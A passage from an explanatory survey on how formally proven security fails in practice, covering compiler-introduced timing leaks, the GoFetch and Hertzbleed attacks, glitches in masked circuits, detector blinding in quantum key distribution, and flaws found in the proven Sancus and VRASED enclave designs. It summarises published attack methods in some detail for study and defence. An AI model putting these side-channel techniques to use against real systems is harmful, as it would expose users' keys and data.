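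AlFardan and Paterson wrote that the attack did not contradict the earlier proof, because the programs had not met its condition. That condition turned out to be difficult to meet. Amazon released s2n, a small TLS library, in 2015 after three external security evaluations. Martin Albrecht and Paterson soon found that it leaked in a similar way, and Amazon corrected it. In *Verifiable side-channel security of cryptographic implementations*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues then reported a bug in the correction that made the leak in the decryption component exploitable again. Random delays elsewhere in s2n still protected programs that used the whole library. Almeida and colleagues concluded that ordinary testing and code review were not enough, and that programmers needed proofs that covered timing.

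### The constant-time model

Such proofs need a model of what an attacker can learn from timing. The usual one gives the attacker a *trace* of the program's execution, which lists every branch the program takes and every memory address it accesses. Many versions also include the inputs to instructions, such as division, whose running time depends on the numbers involved. A program is constant-time if, for every public input p and any two secrets s and s′:

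trace(p, s) = trace(p, s′)

Despite its name, a constant-time program may take longer on a longer message. Its trace can depend on public information, such as the message's length, but not on secrets.

For example, a program may have to choose between two numbers x and y according to a secret bit. The obvious code has a branch that depends on the secret:

```
if bit = 1: return x
else:       return y
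```

A constant-time version computes the answer from both numbers:

```
mask = 0 − bit
return (x AND mask) OR (y AND (NOT mask))
```

If the bit is 1, the mask is all ones and the result is x. If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and the result is y. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases.

The definition compares two runs, which makes it awkward for tools that analyse one run at a time. The tool ct-verif handles this by combining two copies of the program into one. Both copies get the same public inputs but can have different secrets, and an automated solver tries to prove that the copies always take the same branches and access the same addresses. Other tools label every value as public or secret, follow the labels through the program, and reject any program that branches on a secret value or uses one as an address. They can reject some harmless programs, but every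 program that passes is constant-time.

Almeida and colleagues used tools of this kind to produce a machine-checked proof for a version of TLS decryption and encryption in x86 assembly, the language of most desktop processors. According to their theorem, the encryption remains secure even if the attacker obtains the full trace. They had to write their own version partly because the one in OpenSSL, a widely used library, was not constant-time. It had defences against Lucky Thirteen, but its code for the AES cipher read a table at secret-dependent addresses.

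To get from equal traces to equal timing, one needs three further assumptions:

- The processor runs the same program that the tool checked.
- The processor accesses only the memory addresses that the program specifies.
- Two runs with the same trace take the same time.

Almeida and colleagues wrote that they did not justify their leakage model and instead relied on "the wisdom of practitioners". Researchers have since found widely used compilers and processors that violate each of the model's assumptions.

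### Compilers that put the branches back

Programmers usually write constant-time code in a language such as C, which a compiler translates into machine code. The compiler must preserve the program's results, but it may change the branches and addresses to make the program faster. If a tool checked only the source code, the program that the processor runs may have a different trace from the one the tool checked.

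In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers introduce leaks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM, for six types of processor. They ran the compiled libraries in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the traces, excluding leaks already in the source code. Of 5,716 compiled libraries, 429 (7.5%) contained a branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) contained a memory access that did.

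One of the affected libraries was HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its code had no such leaks. Their claim covered an intermediate form of the program, not the final machine code. HACL\* chooses between two values with a mask, as in the example above. An LLVM routine that simplifies arithmetic replaced this pattern with a general "select" operation. Depending on the processor, LLVM then translated the operation into either a branch or a load of the chosen value from an address computed from the secret bit.

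Other leaks came from shortcuts that compilers added. The Botan library adds a carry of 0 or 1 to the upper half of a large number, and some compilers inserted a test that skips the addition when the carry is 0. In one case, GCC did this even with optimisation switched off.

These figures do not show how many libraries an attacker could break, because Schneider and colleagues did not test whether the leaks were exploitable. The most common processor types were also less affected than others. But the team ran each test only eight times and could have missed leaks that appear with rare keys.

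Their study also left out instructions with variable running times, which have caused exploitable leaks. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) cites implementations of Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based, and HQC, another post-quantum scheme. The source code of these implementations divided by a fixed number. Compilers can replace such a division with a multiplication, but some compilers used the processor's division instruction, which takes longer for some numbers than for others.

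One remedy is to check the machine code itself. Another is to change the compiler. *FreeSBee* (2026) does this with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, by adding a step that removes secret-dependent timing differences. However, Schneider and colleagues observe that developers rarely use special compilers for this purpose, because these compilers support fewer processors and language features.

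### GoFetch: a prefetcher that treats data as addresses

Even if the machine code is constant-time, the processor may access addresses the program never specified. Fetching data from main memory is slow, so a component called a prefetcher tries to predict which data a program will need next and copies it into the cache, a small and fast memory. Most prefetchers base their predictions only on the addresses the program has already accessed. Some recent processors also have a *data memory-dependent prefetcher*, which examines the data itself. If a value in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher loads the data stored at that address.

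Different programs often share a cache, and an attacker running a program on the same machine can work out from its own access times which addresses the processor has loaded. If a secret value happens to look like an address, the prefetcher can therefore reveal it, even though the victim's program only does arithmetic with the value. Chen, Wang and colleagues turned this into an attack in *GoFetch* (2024):

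1. The attacker guesses a few bits of the victim's secret key.
2. The attacker sends the victim's program an input that makes an intermediate result look like an address only if the guess is correct.
3. The attacker checks the cache to see whether the prefetcher loaded data from that address, and then moves on to the next bits.

The attack's website, *GoFetch*, reports that the team used Apple computers with M1 processors to extract complete keys from OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman key exchange, RSA decryption in the Go programming language's library, and two post-quantum schemes, Kyber and Dilithium. Apple's M2 and M3 processors had similar prefetchers. Intel's 13th-generation processors had one too, but it activated under narrower conditions and resisted the attack.

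An earlier paper, Augury, discovered Apple's prefetcher but described it as activating only in a few special situations, which would have made attacks on real constant-time code impractical. GoFetch found that the prefetcher treats any value loaded from memory as a possible address.

### Hertzbleed: a clock that depends on the data

Programmers writing constant-time code avoid instructions that take a variable number of clock cycles. But the length of a cycle can also vary, because modern processors adjust their clock frequency as they run, slowing down when they would otherwise use too much power or become too hot. Power consumption depends on the data being processed, so the clock frequency can depend on that data too.

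Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hertzbleed* (2022). In one experiment, every core of an Intel processor repeated the same shift instructions on a 64-bit number. The processor's frequency alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz and stayed at the lower value for longer when the number contained more ones. Power consumption also rose with the number of bits that changed from one value to the next.

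These effects are small and become visible only over millions of cycles, so an attacker has to make a single secret bit affect a very long calculation. Wang and colleagues did this with SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange method. They sent ciphertexts chosen so that one bit of the secret key determined whether an intermediate result became zero. If it did, every later result was zero too. The processor used less power on the zeros, ran at a higher frequency and replied sooner.

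The Hertzbleed attack recovered complete keys from Cloudflare's and Microsoft's SIKE implementations in 36 and 89 hours, respectively, by timing their replies over a network. Both implementations were constant-time, and both companies added defences against the attack. According to the *Hertzbleed Attack* website, Intel stated that the underlying behaviour affects all its processors.

A proof that two runs have the same trace, or even take the same number of cycles, does not rule out this leak. Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings "fundamentally undermine constant-time programming". However, they needed a special property of SIKE to amplify the signal, and the attack does not automatically work against other schemes.

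### Masking and the probing model

Attackers with physical access to a device have long measured its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation directly. The usual defence is *masking*, which splits each secret into random pieces called shares. A secret bit a becomes a0 and a1, where a0 is random and a1 = a ⊕ a0. Each share on its own is uniformly random, so an attacker needs both to learn a.

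The device then has to calculate with the shares without combining them. Cryptographers prove this in the *probing model*, where the adversary may read any t intermediate values in a circuit. The circuit is secure if those t values have the same joint probability distribution whatever the secrets are. With t = 1, for example, the distribution of each individual value must not depend on the secrets.

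To compute a ⊕ b, a circuit can simply combine a0 with b0 and a1 with b1. Computing "a and b", written ab, is harder, because it involves products of shares from both sides. The following circuit uses an additional random bit r:

```
c0 = a0·b0 ⊕ r
c1 = ((r ⊕ a0·b1) ⊕ a1·b0) ⊕ a1·b1
```

Combining c0 and c1 cancels the bit r and leaves ab. An adversary who reads only one intermediate value learns nothing about a or b, so the circuit is secure for t = 1.

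The proof treats each wire as having one value. In a real circuit, signals arrive at different times, and a gate's output can change several times before it settles. Suppose that r and a1·b0 arrive last and that both wires start at 0. Then the output wire for c1 briefly carries

a0·b1 ⊕ a1·b1 = (a0 ⊕ a1)·b1 = a·b1.

If a is 0, this value is always 0. If a is 1, the value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The wire therefore switches more often when a is 1, and an attacker can detect the difference by averaging many power measurements. These transient signals, called glitches, let attackers recover keys from early masked AES chips. The theorem was correct for circuits whose wires carry only their final values.

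Researchers responded with a *robust* probing model, in which an adversary who reads a wire learns all the inputs that could briefly influence it, back to the last register (a storage cell that changes only when the clock ticks). Designers can satisfy this stronger definition by storing freshly randomised values in registers before combining them.

Masked software has a related problem. If a processor overwrites a0 with a1 in the same register, the bits that flip are exactly the 1 bits of a0 ⊕ a1, which is the secret. The program never computes the secret, but the processor's power consumption reveals information about it. In *Verifiable Side-Channel Security*, Gourjon (2024) modeled these effects in detail for a small Arm processor and used the model to verify masked code. Physical measurements indicated that the verification reliably predicted real leakage if the model was good enough.

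That condition is hard to meet in general. *A Methodology to Achieve Provable Side-Channel Security in Real-World Implementations* (Belaïd, Cassiers et al., 2023) notes that masking proofs often rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that engineers mainly rely on measurements to show that a masked device is secure.

### Models that include the processor

The constant-time model also omits instructions that a program never officially executes. When a processor reaches a branch, it predicts the outcome and continues before it knows whether the prediction is right. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded remains in the cache. The Spectre attacks exploit this. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives an example along these lines:

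```
if i < length of A:
    y = A[i]
    z = B[y]
```

An attacker chooses an i that is too large. If the processor wrongly predicts that the test will succeed, it reads a secret from beyond the end of A and uses it as a position in B. The attacker can then work out the secret from the state of the cache. The ordinary trace contains neither access.

Researchers therefore defined *speculative* constant-time, which requires equal traces on mispredicted paths too. Several tools now check for it. *VellSSLH* (2026) describes a system that automatically hardens constant-time C programs against mispredicted branches. The system has a machine-checked basis and works on LLVM's intermediate code, which LLVM must still translate into machine code.

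Adding each newly discovered leak to the model is useful, but it cannot show that the model includes every leak. A *hardware leakage contract* turns the model into a requirement on the processor. It specifies what information each instruction may leak, and the sequence of this information over a run is called the contract trace. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs with the same contract trace and the same initial cache and other internal state look identical to the attacker. A program whose contract trace does not depend on its secrets therefore does not leak them to that attacker on any processor that satisfies the contract.

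Reineke illustrates this with a simple processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, but only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract for this processor could allow division to leak the whole divisor, but a more precise one would allow it to leak only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that allowed it to leak only the number being divided would be false. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) shows how to derive correct contracts automatically for some processors with public designs.

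In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) went further and connected a program to a processor design in a single theorem. They designed a small processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts, and proved that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on what the contract allows. They also proved that a tool for checking compiled programs is correct, and applied it to an implementation of the encryption algorithm Salsa20. The theorem covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers undiscovered timing leaks, as long as they affect the number of cycles.

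Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof at first because the original contract did not list writes to a special register as a leak. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to the address stored in that register, so a secret written there affects which instructions run next. They added the missing rule. Earlier researchers had verified constant-time software without it.

Their theorem still depends on a simplified model of memory, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, and a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language. The theorem does not cover power consumption or timing differences within a clock cycle, so it would not rule out a leak like Hertzbleed. The team has not tested the design as part of a complete chip.

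Commercial processors are much more complicated, and their designs are secret. Reineke writes that current methods for verifying contracts do not scale to them. Outside researchers can only run test programs and look for two inputs that produce the same contract trace but different measurements. Revizor, a tool that does this, has found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

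Arm and Intel now promise that the running time of listed instructions will not depend on the data if a program switches on a particular mode. Arm calls this mode Data-Independent Timing (DIT), and Intel calls it Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT). An extension to RISC-V, an open processor standard, provides a similar guarantee that is always on. But Reineke notes that these promises do not exclude timing differences due to speculative execution, and that nobody has yet expressed the promises precisely as leakage contracts. The modes' effects also vary between chips. According to the *GoFetch* website, switching on DIT disables the prefetcher on Apple's M3 processor, but not on the M1 or M2.

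## Quantum key distribution: security said to rest on the laws of physics

Public-key schemes such as ElGamal and RSA are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain hard. Quantum key distribution (QKD) avoids this dependence. Two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared secret key by exchanging single photons, and quantum mechanics limits what an eavesdropper, Eve, can learn without causing errors. Some AI safety researchers make a similar appeal to physics for hardware that would check proofs. But QKD also needs lasers and detectors, and in 2010 researchers took control of the detectors in two commercial systems.

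### How BB84 works

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the best-known QKD protocol, BB84, in 1984. In a common version, each photon carries one bit in its polarisation, the direction in which the light wave vibrates. Alice can choose between two codes, called bases. In the straight basis, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal basis, −45° means 0 and +45° means 1. If Bob measures a photon in the basis Alice used, he gets her bit. If he uses the other basis, he gets a random bit, and the measurement destroys the original polarisation.

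1. Alice sends a series of photons, choosing a random bit and a random basis for each.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he chooses at random.
3. They publicly announce their bases, but not their bits, and discard every photon for which the bases differ. The remaining bits form the *sifted key*.
4. They publicly compare a random sample of these bits to estimate the error rate, then discard the sample.

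| Alice's bit | Alice's basis | Bob's basis | Bob's result | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight | straight | 0 | yes |
| 1 | straight | diagonal | 0 (random) | no |
| 1 | diagonal | diagonal | 1 | yes |
| 0 | diagonal | straight | 1 (random) | no |
| 1 | straight | straight | 1 | yes |

Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so Eve cannot copy each photon and wait for Alice to announce the basis. Suppose she instead measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement. She picks the wrong basis half the time, and when she does, Bob gets the wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the sifted key is wrong. If Alice and Bob compare 100 bits, the chance that they see no error is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

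Eve can also measure more gently, which causes fewer errors but tells her less. In *Optimal eavesdropping in quantum cryptography. I*, Fuchs, Gisin and colleagues calculated the most she can learn for a given error rate if she attacks the photons one at a time.

Real equipment makes errors even when nobody is listening, but to be safe Alice and Bob assume that Eve caused all of them. If the error rate is too high, they abandon the key. Otherwise they correct the errors and then shorten the key to remove whatever Eve might know, a step called privacy amplification. For example, if Eve knows one of two bits, a and b, but Alice and Bob can't tell which, they can replace both with a ⊕ b, about which she knows nothing.

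### What "unconditional security" means

Cryptographers call QKD *unconditionally secure*, which Renner and Wolf (2023), in *The debate over QKD*, define as immune even to attackers with unlimited computing power. QKD's security theorems show that the outcome of the protocol is within a small distance ε of an ideal one, in which Alice and Bob either abort or share a perfectly secret key. Roughly, ε bounds the probability that something goes wrong unnoticed.

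The theorems do have conditions. Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, list four that every QKD protocol needs and a fifth that ordinary systems add:

- Quantum theory is correct.
- Alice and Bob can stop information from leaking out of their laboratories.
- They can choose the random settings of their devices privately.
- The computers that process their data are trustworthy.
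- Their devices prepare and measure exactly the quantum states that the proof describes, or deviate only in ways it allows for.

Alice and Bob also need a way to authenticate their public messages. Otherwise Eve could pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob, and agree on a separate key with each.

The fifth condition was already known to be difficult to meet. Many systems use, instead of a true single-photon source, a laser so weak that a pulse contains 0.1 photons on average. About 5% of the non-empty pulses then have two or more photons, and Eve could keep one and let the rest continue. Theorists responded with modified protocols and with proofs that allow for such pulses.

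### Blinding the detectors

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues found a much more damaging mismatch in two commercial systems, Clavis2 from ID Quantique and QPN 5505 from MagiQ Technologies (*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, 2010). Both detected photons with avalanche photodiodes. When the voltage across such a diode exceeds a critical level, a single photon sets off an avalanche of current, and the electronics register a click. Below that level, the current is proportional to the brightness of the light, so single photons do not register, but a bright pulse can still produce enough current for a click.

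Lydersen and colleagues shone a continuous laser into the detectors. The resulting current reduced the voltage across the diodes, so that they never reached the critical level and became blind to single photons. Eve could then attack as follows:

1. She measures each of Alice's photons in a random basis.
2. She sends Bob a bright pulse that encodes her result in the same basis.
3. If Bob chooses that basis too, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks. If he chooses the other basis, half the pulse reaches each detector and neither clicks.

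Eve's wrong guesses no longer cause errors, because Bob registers nothing when his basis differs from hers. He loses half the pulses, but QKD links normally lose far more light than that, so Eve can hide the loss.

The method works if a full pulse always causes a click and half a pulse never does. In Clavis2, 932 microwatts was enough to trigger either detector every time, while 647 microwatts or less never triggered either. Half a pulse would be 466 microwatts, well below 647. QPN 5505 also met the condition.

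An earlier attack on a modified commercial system gave the eavesdropper partial information about the key in only 4% of attempts, whereas blinding the detectors would give the eavesdropper the whole key. Lydersen and colleagues showed that the detectors could be controlled, and they designed a complete eavesdropping device but did not build one for the commercial systems.

Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Full-field implementation of a perfect eavesdropper on a quantum cryptography system*, carried out the whole attack on a research system with a 290-metre fibre running through four buildings at the National University of Singapore. In a five-minute test, Eve sent 8,736,719 bright pulses. Of these, 99.75% caused a click, always in the detector she intended. In a later QKD session, she obtained a sifted key of 393,323 bits, identical to Bob's. She could then compute the final key of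 218,462 bits by repeating the processing steps that Alice and Bob discussed in public. The error rate stayed at its usual 5–6%, so nothing alerted Alice and Bob to the attack.

As Lydersen and colleagues pointed out, every QKD security proof makes assumptions about the devices. Blinding violated a documented assumption, but Alice and Bob could not detect the violation from the error rate they monitored.

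ID Quantique added countermeasures, and MagiQ said it had discontinued the model. A light meter at the entrance to Bob's equipment is an obvious defence, but Lydersen and colleagues warned that the security proof would have to include the meter's readings. They also said they did not know how to design a detector that nobody could hack. They saw such attacks as a sign of the field's maturity, and said their results did not rule out provably secure practical QKD.

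### Removing trust in the detectors

Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a more general defence in *Measurement device independent quantum key distribution* (2011). Alice and Bob each send photons to a station between them, which anyone may operate, including Eve. The station measures the two photons jointly and announces, for instance, that their polarisations are opposite. Bob then flips his bit to match Alice's. Anyone who hears the announcement learns that the bits differed, but not which was 1. If the operator measures each photon separately to find out, or lies about the result, errors appear when Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits.

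This removes every attack on the detectors, including undiscovered ones, because the proof assumes nothing about the detectors. Alice and Bob must still trust their light sources. According to the review *Quantum cryptography* (2018), the proof assumes that Eve cannot access the equipment that prepares the photons. The protocols work over long distances. *Bell state measurements in quantum optics* (2025) cites experiments over 404 km of fibre in 2016 and 830 km in 2022, the latter using a related method called twin-field QKD.

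### Testing the devices with Bell's theorem

Device-independent QKD also removes the need to trust the sources. It treats Alice's and Bob's equipment as two boxes with unknown contents and tests them with a game. In each round, Alice's box receives a random bit x and outputs a bit a, while Bob's receives a random bit y and outputs a bit b. The boxes win the round if a and b differ when x and y are both 1, and match otherwise.

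Boxes with a fixed answer to each question can satisfy at most three of the four combinations, so they win at most 75% of the time. Boxes that share *entangled* particles, whose measurement results are correlated more strongly than fixed answers allow, can win up to about 85.4% of the time. Physicists usually convert the winning probability ω into a score S = 4(2ω − 1), which is at most 2 for fixed answers and about 2.83 for ideal quantum boxes.

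A score above 2 shows that the answers did not all exist in advance, so Eve cannot have a complete copy of them. The higher the score, the less she can know. For each of Alice's key bits, Eve's uncertainty is at least

1 − h(½ + ½√(S²/4 − 1)) bits,

where h(p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is 0 when S is 2, and 1 when S reaches its maximum. At S = 2.612, it is about 0.60. Alice and Bob must also subtract the information they reveal while correcting errors.

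If Eve blinded the detectors and controlled their outputs, the score would fall to 2 or below and the protocol would abort. But this works only if Alice and Bob count every round, including those in which a photon is lost. If they ignored those rounds, Eve could fake a high score by making the detectors register nothing whenever the result would lower it. Counting every round is a serious obstacle because long fibres lose most photons. The leading experiments avoid the problem by storing the quantum states in single atoms or ions and starting a round only after a signal confirms that Alice's and Bob's atoms or ions are entangled. Lost photons then slow the experiment down without affecting the score.

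Nadlinger and colleagues produced the first device-independent key this way, with two ions about two metres apart. Two experiments have since reached metropolitan distances, one with ions (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks*) and one with atoms (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*).

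| Experiment | Distance | Secret key | Data collection | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadlinger and colleagues | 2 m | 95,628 bits | 7.9 hours | 3.4 bits per second |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 km of fibre | 1,917 bits | 386 hours | one bit every 12 minutes |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 km of fibre | about 135,300 bits (estimated) | 624 hours | 0.06 bits per second |

Both 2026 teams also reported positive key rates at about 100 km, but only in the *asymptotic* limit, which assumes an unlimited number of rounds. Liu and colleagues had 2,799 rounds at that distance. The fibre was on spools, and Lu and colleagues kept all their equipment in one laboratory. Their key also has a weaker guarantee than Nadlinger's (ε = 10^−5 compared with 10^−10), although they calculated that a stricter setting would still yield a key.

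*An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (Meiers, Haen and colleagues, September 2026) tested a simpler design that needs an atomic memory at only one end. Two weeks of measurements gave an asymptotic estimate of 69 secret bits. The researchers did not claim a secure key, because they had used the same data to tune and evaluate the analysis.

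Faster links may be possible. Lu and colleagues created an entangled pair about once every two seconds. *500 Hz atom-atom entanglement distribution over metropolitan-scale fibers* (2026) reports a rate of 500 per second. A higher rate helps only if the entanglement is also good enough to reach the required score.

### What remains to trust

Device-independent protocols still need the first four conditions on Nadlinger's list, and Nadlinger and colleagues consider isolation the most critical in practice. A box that plays the game perfectly could still contain a hidden transmitter that sends every answer to Eve. Experimenters have to prevent such leaks physically. Before measuring each ion, Nadlinger and colleagues moved it away from the lens that connected it to the fibre. Lu and colleagues used filters that let through less than one ten-millionth of the stray light that could reveal settings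 or results.

Users must also trust the random numbers that choose the questions. If Eve knows the questions in advance, she can prepare fixed answers that win every round. Nadlinger and colleagues used a commercial random number generator, while Lu and colleagues built their own and checked its output with a standard set of statistical tests. Such tests can detect patterns, but they cannot show that nobody else has a copy of the numbers.

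Nadlinger and colleagues also started with a shared secret of about 1.2 million bits, mainly for privacy amplification and authentication. The protocol consumed only 256 of those bits, and they could reuse the rest.

Sceptics doubt that the remaining conditions are worth meeting. *Considerations on Quantum-Based Methods for Communication Security* (2018) gives several of their arguments, including that anyone able to secure such complicated infrastructure could also protect an ordinary cable against wiretapping. That argument is weaker against device-independent QKD, which needs secure laboratories but allows Eve to control the fibre between them. Like QKD, ordinary encryption needs private keys, trustworthy computers and protection against leaks.

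### The agencies and their critics

*Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* states that the US National Security Agency does not recommend QKD for national security systems unless the technology overcomes a list of limitations, which Renner and Wolf quote. The agency objects that QKD does not authenticate the sender, needs special equipment, and is easy to disrupt. Long links need relay stations that hold the key, which adds costs and gives insiders a chance to steal it. The agency also objects that a real system's security is what its hardware and engineering achieve, "not the theoretical unconditional security from the laws of physics."

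European agencies broadly agree. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and French, Dutch and Swedish agencies published a joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* (2024). *QKD security from BSI's perspective* (Hemmert, 2024) summarWises its conclusions that QKD can provide information-theoretic security in theory, but cannot replace current methods in the vast majority of uses and is not yet mature enough. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, the French agency ANSSI accepts QKD as an extra layer of defence on some direct links, but prefers post-quantum cryptography such as ML-KEM, which runs on ordinary computers. It adds that the overwhelming majority of current attacks do not exploit weaknesses in cryptography.

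Renner and Wolf answer that post-quantum schemes can fail overnight if someone finds a better algorithm. SIKE, the scheme targeted by the Hertzbleed timing attack, was an alternate candidate for a US standard in 2022. Within months, researchers broke the scheme itself on a single core of an ordinary computer. A better algorithm would not invalidate QKD's theorems. Even if Alice and Bob authenticate their messages with a scheme that someone later breaks, Eve cannot recover the key, because she would have had to impersonate one of them at the time.

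Renner and Wolf largely agree with the agencies, however, about the security of actual devices. They rate it "bad" for QKD today and "reasonably good" for post-quantum cryptography. They expect device-independent protocols to reverse this eventually, but their long-term forecast assumes universal quantum computers connected by a quantum network. Until then, they recommend encrypting each message twice, once with a post-quantum scheme and once with a key from QKD, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

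## Trusted hardware: proven embedded enclaves and Intel SGX

Even device-independent QKD needs computers that Alice and Bob can trust, and processor designers have tried to provide them through hardware features. An *enclave* is a region of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system. *Remote attestation* lets a device report what software it is running to a remote party, in a form that malware should not be able to fake. Researchers have proved that some small processors provide these features securely, but nobody has proved this for the whole of Intel's SGX, the best-known commercial system.

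*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) attacked two of the proven designs, VRASED and Sancus. Both extend an open-source version of the MSP430, a low-power chip used in cars and utility meters. Van Bulck and Piessens had co-written one of the proofs.

### What the two proofs guaranteed

VRASED provides remote attestation. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, describe the procedure:

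1. The verifier sends the device a new number, called a challenge.
2. The device uses a secret key to compute a MAC over the challenge and the contents of its memory.
3. The verifier checks whether the MAC matches the memory contents it expects.

Malware changes the memory and therefore the MAC. To escape detection, it would have to steal the key or move itself around while the device computes the MAC. VRASED adds a hardware module that lets only the attestation code read the key and prevents anything from interrupting that code. The team used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, to verify each part of the module. They then used a theorem prover to show that the parts together produce accurate reports.

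The theorem assumes an adversary who controls all the other software on the device but cannot physically tamper with the hardware. It also rests on seven stated axioms about the processor and the compiler, including that the compiler preserves the meaning of the MAC code, which comes from the verified library HACL\*. The effort exposed a flaw in an earlier design called SMART, whose developers had assumed that an instruction to disable interrupts takes effect at once. In the short delay before it did, malware could have stolen the key.

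Sancus provides enclaves, and its proof concerns interrupts. An interrupt makes the processor pause one program and run another piece of code, the handler. The attacker is allowed to control both the timer that triggers interrupts and the handler. Piessens (2023), in *Mitigating interrupt-driven attacks against enclaved execution*, gives an example of what this can reveal:

```
if secret:  NOP; NOP         (two instructions of one cycle each)
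else:       ADD @R5+, R6     (one instruction of two cycles)
```

Both branches take two cycles, so an attacker can't tell them apart by their total running time. But a processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt. If the interrupt arrives during the first cycle, the handler starts one cycle later if the enclave is executing the ADD than if it is executing the other branch.

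Delaying the handler hides this difference, but the attacker could still time how long the enclave takes to finish after it resumes, or count how many interrupts fit into its run. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020) therefore proposed adding idle cycles both before and after the handler, so that the delay before the handler and the time the enclave needs to finish both stay constant.

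By the accompanying theorem, if an attacker without interrupts cannot tell two enclaves apart, an attacker with interrupts cannot either. An enclave can still leak its secrets through careless programming, but interrupts should not create new leaks. According to the paper, the design depends on each instruction having a predictable running time.

### The search for mismatches

Bognar and colleagues checked the models' assumptions by hand against the behaviour of the real designs. They then wrote attack programs and ran them in a simulator that reproduces the hardware designs cycle by cycle. They found many attacks, each violating a property that the designers had proved.

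Some of the flaws were mistakes in deductive reasoning. The rest came from false assumptions. Either the hardware did something the model ruled out, or the attacker had an ability the model left out.

Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven places where the study found that the Sancus hardware differed from its model:

| In the model | In the hardware |
|---|---|
| An instruction takes at most 6 cycles | One instruction takes 7 |
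| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one extra cycle |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once per interrupt | It can resume several times |
| A handler cannot restart the enclave it interrupted | It can |
| There is only one enclave | There can be several |
| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

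The processor calculates its padding from the 6-cycle limit. If an interrupt arrives just as a 2-cycle instruction begins, the processor waits another 4 cycles after the instruction finishes. If the instruction takes 6 cycles, the processor adds no wait, so the handler starts after 6 cycles in both cases. But one instruction, which copies data between two locations in code memory, takes 7 cycles. Padding cannot shorten that delay, so the attacker can recognise the instruction. The mistake was easy to make, since De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also describe MSP430 instructions as taking 1 to 6 cycles.

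Access to unprotected memory can leak a secret even when timing reveals nothing. For example, an enclave might write 42 to a public location and then idle for a cycle if its secret is 0, but idle first and then write if its secret is 1. An attacker who waits for the enclave to finish sees 42 in both cases, but one who interrupts it during the first step sees 42 if the secret is 0 and the old value if it is 1.

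The study's most sophisticated attack used *direct memory access* (DMA), which allows other components to read and write memory without going through the processor. One of VRASED's axioms is that a particular signal always shows which address a DMA request is accessing, so the hardware module can block requests for the key. But none of the axioms covers how long a request takes. According to ORSHIN's *Attack Defense Framework*, if a program and a DMA request try to use memory at the same time, they compete for the connection to it, and an attacker may be able to detect this. For example, an enclave might read memory in its third cycle only if a secret bit is 1. An attacker could schedule a DMA request for that cycle and learn the bit from whether the request is delayed. The attacker never reads any protected data, so a rule about which addresses DMA may access does not prevent the leak.

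### Patches, and what they missed

Bognar and colleagues published patches for the flaws in the hardware designs, but warned that the patches were "ad-hoc" and could not rule out other vulnerabilities.

Busi, Focardi and Luccio tested the Sancus patches with a tool called ALVIE. It runs many combinations of attacker and enclave programs on a simulator generated from the hardware design, builds a model of how the system responds for each secret, and compares the models. ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches in the original design and found that the patches for those six worked. It could not test the seventh, which requires more than one enclave, because it cannot yet create more than one. Its guarantees are statistical and, at the settings used, give about 96% confidence that a comparison is correct with a probability of at least 96%. They also apply only to the kinds of enclave and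 attacker that the user describes.

The tool then found two new leaks in the patched design. Both involve an enclave that resets the processor, either deliberately or by attempting a forbidden memory access. If the enclave resets immediately for one secret and a cycle later for another, an attacker without interrupts sees the same reset either way. But with a well-timed interrupt, the attacker's handler runs only if the reset comes later.

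In the model, these events raise an exception instead of resetting the processor. The attacker can observe this signal directly, so the enclave is insecure even without interrupts and the theorem does not cover it. If engineers changed the hardware to match the model, the theorem would hold again, but these enclaves would leak to weaker attackers than before. Busi and colleagues suggest that the hardware could ignore the forbidden actions instead, which would stop the leaks but require a new proof.

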